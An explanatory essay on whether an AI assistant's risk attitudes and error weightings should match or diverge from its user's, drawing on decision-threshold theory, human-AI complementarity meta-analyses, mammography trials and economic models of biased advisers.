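# Should an AI assistant's preferences differ from its user's? Risk attitudes, dissent and joint decisions

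## Preferences, errors and how joint decisions are scored

AI systems now advise people on diagnoses, bail hearings and driving routes, and in most of these settings a person still makes the final choice. A joint decision is one a person makes after receiving an AI's advice, or one the two make by sharing control. An obvious approach is to match the assistant's preferences to its user's. Some designers instead propose a divergent assistant, which deliberately has a different risk attitude, set of priorities or degree of scepticism. Whether that improves joint decisions depends partly on what counts as an improvement, which is hard to settle.

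A clinician examines a sample of breast cells. The software estimates a 15% chance of cancer, and the clinician thinks that is about right. The clinician would not investigate further, but the software recommends sending the sample to an expert for review. They disagree about how bad it would be to miss a cancer compared with putting a healthy patient through more tests, even though neither has misread the cells.

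### The decision threshold

Decision theory handles this case with a threshold, the probability above which it makes sense to act. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing and that the chance of cancer is p. Flagging the sample produces a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Leaving the sample alone has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging is therefore the cheaper option when

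p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

The threshold for flagging a sample depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A clinician who counts a miss as four times as bad should flag when p is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. Software that uses a ratio of nine to one should flag above 0.10. At p = 0.15, with the loss from a false alarm set at 1, flagging has an expected loss of 0.85 under either ratio. Not flagging has an expected loss of 0.60 under the clinician's ratio and 1.35 under the software's, so the two recommend different actions even though they agree on the probability. Both would leave the sample unflagged below 0.10 and flag it above 0.20, so this kind of disagreement arises only between those thresholds.

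Neither ratio is unusual. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 for this sort of escalation. These imply that a missed cancer is between 19 times (at 0.05) and 2.33 times (at 0.30) as bad as an unnecessary referral.

The formula goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* describes their model as a way to find the probability at which a doctor or patient is indifferent between treating and not treating. In real medicine, patients can come to harm even after a correct decision. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with a model that predicts ovarian cancer. It measures the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe illness: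 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors catch and treat, 5 for unneeded surgery and 0 for correctly leaving a patient alone. Catching and treating a cancer therefore reduces the harm by 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. This only works if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 15 in 100 patients with a 15% estimate have the disease.

### Other ways an assistant can differ

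An assistant and its user can differ in how serious they consider one kind of error relative to another, and they can also differ in risk attitude. People often confuse the two. Wynants and colleagues, for example, suggest that a risk-averse person might tolerate more unnecessary operations for each cancer found, which is a claim about the relative seriousness of errors. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses the term "risk attitude" more narrowly. In its example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the first and are certain of one at the second. Nate takes the gamble and Kate doesn't. They agree on the values and probabilities but differ in how much they will give up on average to avoid a bad result.

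Two bets can have the same average payoff but very different spreads. A coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected value of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet. One can object that Kate just values reliability, so reliability belongs in her utilities and there is no separate risk attitude to explain. Many decision theorists also hold that a rational agent maximises expected utility and ignores spread. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that people are mostly risk averse, so anyone who builds an assistant for them has to deal with risk attitudes, whether or not those attitudes are rational.

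If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, leaving the sample has a lower average loss than flagging it (0.60 against 0.85). But leaving it carries a 15% chance of a loss of 4, while the loss from flagging is never more than 1, so a risk-averse clinician might flag it anyway. An observer who sees only one flagged sample can't tell whether the clinician is risk-averse or thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

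An assistant can also weigh goals differently from its user. A judge who sets bail has to balance public safety and the smooth running of the court against the harms of jailing someone. Software that gave more weight to those harms would recommend release more often. Priorities affect how serious each error is judged to be, but someone must first decide which harms to count. Where specialist care has long waiting lists, a false alarm also delays treatment for another patient. Whether that delay counts depends on whether the assistant's job is to serve only the patient being seen or everyone who is waiting.

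Agents can also differ in how much evidence they demand before acting. *Rational decision making in medicine* treats the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the yes-or-no choice to act. On that view, an agent's demand for evidence is just its threshold. But it seems possible for two agents to share a best estimate of 0.15 and a cost ratio, yet disagree about whether the estimate is reliable enough to act on. One might act while the other orders another test because the estimate is based on only a few similar cases. The second agent's attitude is closely related to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are uncertain.

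All four of these differ from having different information. If the software had access to an earlier scan and put the risk at 30%, showing the clinician the scan might end the disagreement. They also differ from mistakes. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) lists the places where a decision can go wrong: a person can start from the wrong prior beliefs, fail to extract the information on the screen, update badly on it, or pick the wrong action given their updated beliefs. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes what people truly prefer from their noisy attempts to act on it.

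A rough way to tell preferences from errors is to imagine that both parties see the same data and reason without mistakes. Any remaining disagreement is a difference in preference. This test is hard to apply in practice because a different threshold also produces different errors. At a threshold of 0.20, the ovarian cancer model catches 93% of cancers and correctly leaves 80% of benign tumours unflagged. At 0.10, it catches 97% of cancers and leaves 70% of benign tumours unflagged. The two thresholds reflect different views of how bad a missed cancer is relative to a false alarm, but someone who saw only the error rates could easily conclude that they came from two models of different skill.

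### What it means for a team to do better

Researchers use two standards to score joint decisions. Augmentation means the person does better with the AI than without it. Complementarity, sometimes called synergy, means the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two of the studies show how these measures can give different results. The counts below cover only cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's differed.

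| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone, correct | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone, correct | 80% | 73% |
| Final decision, correct | 77% | 80% |
| Underreliance: AI right, clinician stayed wrong | 238 of 284 | 251 of 1,078 |
| Overreliance: AI wrong, clinician gave up a right answer | 21 of 223 | 540 of 1,494 |
| Augmentation | Yes | Yes |
| Complementarity | No | Yes |

The knee radiologists improved slightly with the AI's help, but they would have done better still by copying it. If clinicians never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they beat the AI only when they override it correctly more often than wrongly, and they beat their own unaided record only when they switch to its answer correctly more often than wrongly. Campagner and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. The radiologists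 overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, while the endoscopists overrode it correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times.

The paper calls the failure in the knee study and three others a "dominance trap", and suggests that a strong AI makes people too reliant on it to correct it. The counts don't fit that explanation very well. In all four studies, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones and clinicians rarely gave up a correct answer, so they seem to have trusted themselves too much.

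Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found several competing ways of counting overreliance and underreliance. One common method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake unaided. By that method, the radiologists over-relied in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong. If one counts only cases where their initial answer was right, the figure is 9%.

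Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose measuring payoffs instead of right and wrong answers. They calculate the loss from following advice too often or too rarely separately from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. This helps when evaluating assistants whose preferences differ from their users', because an assistant that only made people more suspicious could change how often they follow advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

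### The usual experiment

In most experiments, as in these clinical studies, the participant makes a first judgement, sees the advice and then makes a final judgement. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. Without the first judgement, researchers can't tell whether someone followed the AI or already agreed with it. But committing to an answer before seeing the advice is known to slow people down and make them think, so the results may not carry over to software that shows its recommendation straight away. The participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

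A good experiment also needs an AI-alone condition, in which researchers score the AI's own answers on the same cases. Without one, the knee study would look like a small success. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, notes that a study without this condition can establish augmentation but not synergy. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, only 171 of 1,955 effect sizes came with an AI-alone comparison.

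The law sometimes prevents researchers from testing an algorithm that decides alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly selected group of cases. The algorithm never decided a case by itself. When the judge imposed cash bail, nobody could observe what the arrestee would have done if released without it. The researchers could therefore only calculate upper and lower bounds on how the algorithm would have performed relative to the judge.

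Their interim results, from 1,891 cases, show that whether the judge or the algorithm does better can depend on how heavily each type of error is weighted. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, the judge alone did better than the algorithm alone if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. For new violent crime, the cutoff was 0.35. The results did not show the algorithm doing better at any ratio they tried.

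### Whose preferences define a good decision

The bail study raises a problem for every test of a divergent assistant. If the user and the assistant weigh errors differently, someone has to decide whose weights count. For example, if 100 breast samples each have a 15% chance of cancer, flagging none of them would produce 15 misses on average, and flagging all of them would produce 85 false alarms.

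| Scoring rule | Cost of leaving all | Cost of flagging all | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (errors count equally) | 15 | 85 | Leave |
| Clinician's ratio, 4 to 1 | 60 | 85 | Leave |
| Software's ratio, 9 to 1 | 135 | 85 | Flag |

If the software persuades the clinician to flag every sample, the joint decision gets better by the software's standard and worse by the clinician's. The advice also looks very poor when scored by accuracy, but accuracy isn't a neutral measure. Wynants and colleagues point out that minimising the number of misclassifications assumes both kinds of error are equally harmful, an assumption that is rarely appropriate in medicine.

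Accuracy tasks avoid the problem when everyone accepts that the aim is to get the most answers right, as in a quiz with a fixed payment for each correct answer. In many experiments, the aim is less clear. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't call a participant's choice flawed unless they told the participant enough to work out the best choice, including how they would score it. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human choices, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

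One of their examples, in which a participant decides whether to book a flight that might be late, shows how this can go wrong. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Declining loses $0.50 if the flight would have been on time and earns $0.80 if it would have been late. Under this rule, a participant should decline whenever the chance of delay is above about 36%. A participant who never saw the payoffs and tried to be right as often as possible would book at anything under 50%. At a 40% risk of delay, that participant would book, and the researchers would record an error even though the participant only had a different preference.

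Telling participants the payoffs fixes this, but it also replaces their preferences with the experimenter's. Such a study can show whether a divergent assistant helps people earn more under those payoffs, but not whether it serves what they care about outside the laboratory.

The user's own weights aren't always the obvious standard either. In the breast example, the user is the clinician, but the patient bears the consequences, and physicians tend to value health outcomes differently from patients. Wynants and colleagues think the patients' views ultimately matter more. If so, an assistant that diverged from the clinician might be closer to the right answer because its weights were closer to the patient's.

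Joint decisions are even harder to score when they depend on the user's values. When someone chooses a film, there may be no correct answer apart from that person's tastes. Song and colleagues note that, without an objective ranking of the options, the performance of the AI alone is "not well-defined", so the usual test for complementarity has no fixed baseline. They use a standard called uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the algorithm than alone, judged by their own values. This works as long as those values don't change. If an assistant leads its user to care about different things, the same choice can be good by the user's old values and bad by the new ones, or the reverse.

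## The view that the stronger party should decide alone

The simplest alternative to a divergent assistant is to measure how well the person and the AI do separately, then let the better one decide alone. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they could see the AI's predictions. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so leaving the decisions to it would have been more accurate.

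If most teams are like this one, changing the assistant's preferences addresses the wrong problem. The participants scored four points lower than the AI because they overrode it in the wrong cases. A more cautious or argumentative AI would have given them different advice, but they would still have had to decide which advice to reject, and they were barely better than chance at the task itself. Letting the AI decide would have recovered all four points without any redesign.

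### The experimental record

The broadest evidence comes from the October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments with generative AI. They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, by convention a medium-sized effect, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

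This repeats an earlier finding by the same researchers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The two sets of studies barely overlap. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Effect sizes with an AI-alone condition | 370 | 171 |
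| Team against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the 2024 data, team performance depended heavily on who was better alone. Teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In a second task in Cabrera's experiment, participants classified pictures of birds with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

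There may be a more mundane explanation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. People who keep most of their own answers but take some good advice will do somewhat better than they would alone, whether or not the AI is stronger. On hotel reviews, the AI's help raised participants' scores by 14 points, which still left them below the AI because it had started 18 points ahead. On birds, its help added only 9 points, but the participants already outscored the AI. Skill at judging advice probably matters too, since the AI's help removed almost half of the participants' errors on birds and less than a third on hotel reviews.

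Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2024 that teams scored 0.27 below their better member when choosing from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above when producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain was not clearly different from zero, but the gap between the two kinds of task was. The researchers think creative work has routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision. Assistants whose preferences differ from their users' are mostly meant to help with decisions, the kind of task on which teams did worse.

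These averages are a poor guide to any particular system. About 94% of the variation in the 2026 comparison of teams with their better member is not due to sampling error. Leaving out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers pick the better member after seeing the scores, while a hospital or a court has to pick in advance.

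The 2026 paper describes its tests of what makes teams succeed as exploratory. It doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, and experiments that differ in one respect often differ in others. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction. When a different company's model rechecked samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but a sample of 30 could easily miss occasional errors.

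### Why people waste good advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied disagreements between people and AI in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and in about 13 it disagreed and was wrong. People switched to the right advice only 34% of the time, although they resisted the wrong advice 80% of the time. These averages give a rough estimate of how many of the 34 disagreements each method would settle correctly.

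| Who settles the disagreement | Correct, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| The person, ignoring the AI | 13 |
| The person, after seeing the AI's advice | about 18 |
| The AI | 21 |
| A second person who hasn't seen the advice | about 21 |

Berger and colleagues recommend using the second person as a tiebreaker. This method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and it beat the AI alone in the datasets where ordinary advice already did. But it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and by the rough count above, it only matches the AI on average. A sceptic could reasonably object to paying two people for accuracy that the AI achieves alone.

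Experts also make poor use of advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with professional radiologists. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average AI predictions did not. The radiologists put too little weight on the predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, the best system sends most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

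### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no formula for deciding whom to trust is safe if it uses only each party's probability. This limits how far such a formula could help people, who may be bad at making that decision themselves.

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the probability that a patient is ill, and both are calibrated. A deterministic combination rule assigns a fixed yes-or-no answer to each pair of probabilities. For example, it might average them and answer yes above 50%, or follow whichever party is more confident. Peng and colleagues call such a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, whatever the patients are like. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.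 Any other rule will therefore be less accurate than both parties in some settings.

Their proof contains a recipe for building such settings, and a small one needs only 18 patients. These are the first nine:

| Patients | Truth | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.54 |
| 1 | Ill | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Ill | 1 | 3/4 | 0.88 |

Both parties are calibrated. The person gives three patients a 1/3 chance of being ill, and one of them is. The AI gives eight patients a 3/4 chance, and six of them are ill. With a cut-off of 50%, the person makes one mistake, by clearing an ill patient, and the AI makes two, by calling two healthy patients ill. Averaging their estimates leads to the same two mistakes as the AI's. If nine more patients are added with the person's and the AI's estimates swapped, each party makes three mistakes over all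 18 patients. Averaging leads to four, and so does following the more confident party.

The estimates are calibrated separately but not jointly. Whenever one party puts a patient at 1/3 and the other at 3/4, the patient is healthy. Someone with records of both estimates and the outcomes could learn this pattern and make no mistakes. So complementarity is possible, but it requires knowing how the two parties' errors are related, or having a good reason to think they are independent.

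The theorem gives the sceptic only limited support. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often mixing fails in practice. It also applies only when both kinds of error count equally, and Peng and colleagues leave the question open for most other scoring rules. Always following one party guarantees only that the result is no worse than the worse party's. Picking the better party requires records of how each has done, and if those records cover the same cases, one could also use them to start building a good combination.

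The theorem does apply to some divergent assistants. Suppose a clinic sends a sample for review whenever either the clinician or a deliberately cautious AI would flag it. This combination rule is deterministic, so in some settings it will be less accurate than either party alone with a 50% cut-off. But the clinic chose a cautious AI because it thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm, and accuracy counts both errors equally.

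### Designs that beat the average

Defenders of joint decisions reply that some designs work despite the poor average results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and found that only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have little chance to find out when the AI is reliable. In studies where the AI explained its answers, teams fell short of the better member by 0.31 without feedback and beat it by 0.30 with feedback. The gain is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study compared groups that differed only in whether they got feedback.

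The averages also give little information about assistants whose preferences differ from their users'. For the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues coded eleven features of each study, including the type of task, the type of participant and whether the AI explained itself. They didn't code the AI's risk attitude, its threshold or its willingness to disagree, so the analysis can't show whether choosing those more carefully would help. Trials in which an AI plays devil's advocate come closer to testing this.

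A sceptic can fairly answer that an untested remedy is no reason to keep people involved when the AI is already better. That seems right for tasks like spotting fake reviews, where errors are easy to count and someone has tested the AI alone. The argument is weaker for most of the systems in the 2026 analysis, because nobody ran that test.

### Dividing the work

People and AI can also divide a job between them rather than make every decision together. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams with some division of labour did better, whether measured against people alone or against whichever of the two performed better alone. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed the division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

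A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening divided the work in this way. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

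Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and the true negative rate was 98.5% in both groups. Cancer was diagnosed between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 with the AI and 1.76 without it. This showed that screening with the AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

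The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it shows augmentation but can't show complementarity. It also can't separate the effect of dividing up the scans from the effect of helping radiologists read them. The AI might have done as well by itself, and there is some evidence for this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, close enough to count as no worse. One radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many as standard reading.

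*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each scan in about 116,000 cases. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the radiologist found 7.54, but the AI would have called back 65 women per 1,000 for more tests, compared with 55 for the radiologist. Whether finding about two more cancers justifies ten more recalls depends on how one weighs missed cancers against unnecessary recalls. If the AI decided alone, someone would still have to make that judgement when choosing its threshold, and no radiologist would be there to correct a bad choice.

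Sceptics can accept much of the argument for dividing the work, because if each case goes to whoever is better at that kind, one party still decides it alone. According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with radiologists, and the physician Eric Topol want clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI instead of a blended workflow.

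When a person and an AI divide the work, though, the AI that does best alone may not be the best one to use. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) proves this for a person who chooses which categories of case to hand over. Suppose half the cases are photographs and half are documents, and the person gets 90% of photographs right but only 50% of documents. One AI gets 80% of each right. Another gets 60% of photographs and 95% of documents. Alone, the first AI scores 80% and the second 77.5%. But if the person keeps the photographs and hands over the documents, the team scores 85% with the first AI and 92.5% with the second. This result depends on the person knowing which cases to hand over.

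### What happens as AI improves

The case for delegation gets stronger as AI overtakes people on more tasks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how this depends on the way people use advice. In their model, a person and an AI each have noisy evidence about some quantity, and the person already knows part of the AI's evidence. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly allows for this overlap, but someone with correlation neglect treats the AI's estimate as independent confirmation and so counts the shared evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found this mistake, among others, in radiologists.

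Let a, h and b be the precision of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and their shared starting beliefs, where precision is one divided by the variance. Let s be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and T = a + h + b. The expected squared error is 1/(a + b) for the AI alone and 1/T + 2sa/T² for a person who double-counts. With h = b = 1 and s = 0.45, the errors are:

| | AI as precise as the person | AI twice as precise |
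|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Person with AI, double-counting | 0.433 | 0.363 |
| Person with AI, combining perfectly | 0.420 | 0.331 |

When the person and the AI are equally precise, even a person who double-counts does better with the AI than either does alone. When the AI is twice as precise, that person does worse with the AI's help than the AI does alone. A person who combines the evidence perfectly still improves on the AI, but by only 0.002, because the AI already has 90% of the person's evidence. In this example, the AI alone overtakes the person who double-counts once it is about 1.55 times as precise. Amin and colleagues prove that such a point always exists for people who double-count and never exists for people who combine the evidence perfectly.

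A similar model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) supports withholding a weak AI's advice, showing the advice of a somewhat better AI, and letting a strong enough AI decide alone. If that is right, work on assistants' preferences is useful only for tasks where the AI is good enough to advise but not to decide alone, and each task will stay in that range for a limited time. Teaching people to use advice well could extend that time, as could building an AI to supply what its user lacks. In this model, such an AI can raise the team's accuracy even if its own accuracy stays the same.

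Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a rare error in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth including people who catch such errors even if the AI is more accurate on average. Sometimes law or ethics also requires a person to decide. The practical question is then whether the AI improves that person's decisions, which its preferences could affect however strong it becomes.

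### Choices that depend on the user's values

Letting the stronger party decide alone requires a standard for judging which party is stronger. When a question has a factual answer, better prediction can make differences in preference matter less. In the breast-cell example, the clinician and the software disagree only about samples with a risk between 10% and 20%. A more accurate AI would usually give estimates closer to 0% or 100%, so fewer samples would fall in that range.

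Better prediction doesn't help in the same way when the options involve a trade-off between things the user cares about. Suppose an AI could forecast exactly how long a patient would live, and in how much pain, with and without an operation. The patient might still prefer a shorter life with less pain. Knowing more about what will happen doesn't make the AI the stronger party in judging which life is better for this patient.

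A sceptic could reply that people often choose badly by their own standards because they get tired, overlook options and change their minds for no good reason. An AI that knew a patient's values well might apply them more consistently than the patient does. Even so, the AI would be deciding by the patient's values, so anyone who wants to delegate such choices has to get the user's preferences right first.

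## The view that the assistant should share the user's preferences

If an assistant's job is to serve its user's values, the obvious design is to give it those values. A travel assistant would risk a tight connection only when its user would, and diagnostic software would flag a sample at the same level of risk as the clinician would. Defenders of this view want the assistant to share the user's preferences, but not necessarily the user's beliefs. The difference matters because the most familiar complaint about such assistants, that they only tell people what they want to hear, is mostly about beliefs.

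### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy represents its user, so it should copy the user's risk attitude as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool only has to get good results, so its developers choose its risk attitude or offer users a few to choose from, as investment firms do with conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

In the restaurant example, a proxy would gamble on the fashionable restaurant for Nate and book the mediocre one for Kate. A tool with one fixed attitude to risk would make the same choice for both, so one of them would get a choice they wouldn't have made themselves.

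Which model is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot, and the bet leaves the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. The client has lost nothing if their caution was only a strategy for having enough money, but the adviser has still wronged them if they also care about not having their savings gambled. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first way of valuing caution suits tools and the second suits proxies.

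Matching the user's preferences also affects the user's responsibility for what the assistant does. When an assistant arranges a dinner in its user's name, the user can usually treat the result as their own doing. But if the assistant acts far more recklessly or timidly than the user would, the user may reasonably deny responsibility for what it did.

The case for matching an assistant's preferences to its user's is strongest when the user is the main person affected. A self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, because other people would bear much of the risk.

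### The same-threshold argument

The simplest formal argument for matching assumes that the user knows nothing about the case except what the assistant reports, and that the assistant can only answer yes or no. Suppose the software calculates the probability that a breast sample is cancerous. The clinician considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, so she wants to flag every sample with a probability above 0.20. If the software also uses 0.20, it always gives the answer she would have chosen after seeing the probability, and no other threshold does better by her standards.

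For example, suppose that 70 of 100 samples have a 5% risk, 20 have a 15% risk and 10 have a 60% risk. The losses below use the clinician's weights and assume that the clinician follows the software.

| Software's threshold | Samples flagged | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (matched) | 10 | 30 |
| 0.10 (more cautious) | 30 | 35 |
| 0.70 (less cautious) | 0 | 50 |

The clinician can't fix this by distrusting the cautious software's flags. On average, 9 of the 30 samples it flags (30%) are cancerous, so the clinician should still follow every flag, including the 20 they would have left alone if they had seen the probabilities.

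Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, prove a version of this for a policy maker who is considering a project. The project is worth p + e to the policy maker, where p is the policy maker's leaning towards it and e is an unknown quantity, equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and t. An adviser with leaning a knows e and says yes whenever a + e is positive. A policy maker who follows the advice can expect a payoff of

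[p(t + a) + (t² − a²)/2] / 2t.

The policy maker's expected payoff is highest when a = p, so the best adviser has the same leaning as the policy maker. With p = 2 and t = 10, that adviser gives an expected payoff of 3.6, while an adviser with a leaning of −2 gives 3.2. An adviser with a leaning of −6 or below is worthless, because it says no so often that the policy maker does best to go ahead regardless, for an expected payoff of 2.

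The formula also shows that a small mismatch does little harm. As long as the policy maker still follows the advice, the loss from a mismatch is (p − a)²/4t. With an adviser whose leaning is 1 instead of 2, the policy maker would lose only 0.025. So this is a good argument against assistants that differ a lot from their users, but a weak one against those that differ slightly.

The argument also depends heavily on the software giving only a yes-or-no answer. If the software reported the probability honestly, the clinician could apply their own threshold, and the software's preferences wouldn't matter. But many assistants have to condense what they know. An agent that books a flight, or picks three job applicants out of a thousand, makes many choices its user never sees, and it needs some threshold to make them.

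An assistant that shares its user's goals may still need a different threshold from the user's for recommending a risky option. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) studies people who react to a recommendation itself as well as to the information in it. For instance, a doctor might hesitate to override software because they expect more blame for a mistake that went against its advice. The paper proves that the best threshold for advising such people generally differs from the one the algorithm should use if it decided alone. If safe recommendations make people avoid risky options too often, the software may need to recommend the risky option more readily.

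### Why a like-minded adviser's warning counts

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a rational decision maker should sometimes consult an adviser who shares their leaning rather than one who leans the other way, even if the like-minded adviser is no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a policy recommends against it, the recommendation is surprising, so the leader learns something from it that they couldn't learn from a neutral adviser's warning.

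Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a project is sound and can ask one of two advisers. Each adviser learns the truth half the time. When they don't, the enthusiast says "go ahead" and the sceptic says "stop". This is how Montanari and Nunnari (2023), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, model biased advice. Over 100 such projects, the averages are:

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Says "stop" | 10 projects, all unsound | 60 projects, 20 unsound |
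| Says "go ahead" | 90 projects, 10 unsound | 40 projects, none unsound |
| Manager's best response to "stop" | Stop | Go ahead anyway |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 80 |

The manager would be right 80 times without any advice, so the sceptic adds nothing. After the sceptic says "stop", the project still has a two-in-three chance of being sound. The enthusiast says "stop" only when the project is unsound.

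People don't seem to use such advisers very well, though. Montanari and Nunnari asked 201 participants to guess the colour of a ball after consulting one of two biased experts. In the version with the same numbers as the example above, participants chose the like-minded expert 70% of the time. They followed that expert's warnings 86% of the time, although the warnings were always right. They followed the opposed expert's contrary advice 47% of the time, when they should have ignored it. Overall, advice improved their accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, out of a possible 8.7.

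In another version, the opposed expert knew the answer 70% of the time and the like-minded one only 30%. The like-minded expert was still more useful because participants started with such a strong belief. Participants chose the like-minded expert only 24% of the time and did 3.4 points worse than if they had ignored all advice. Calvert's argument works for someone who reasons correctly about bias, but many people seem to give too much weight to opposition.

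A like-minded adviser also has a disadvantage over time. The enthusiast agrees with the manager 90 times out of 100, and each agreement should raise the manager's confidence from 80% to 89%. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, finds that a preference for like-minded advisers who give coarse advice can polarise opinion, and can make a bias permanent when information is costly.

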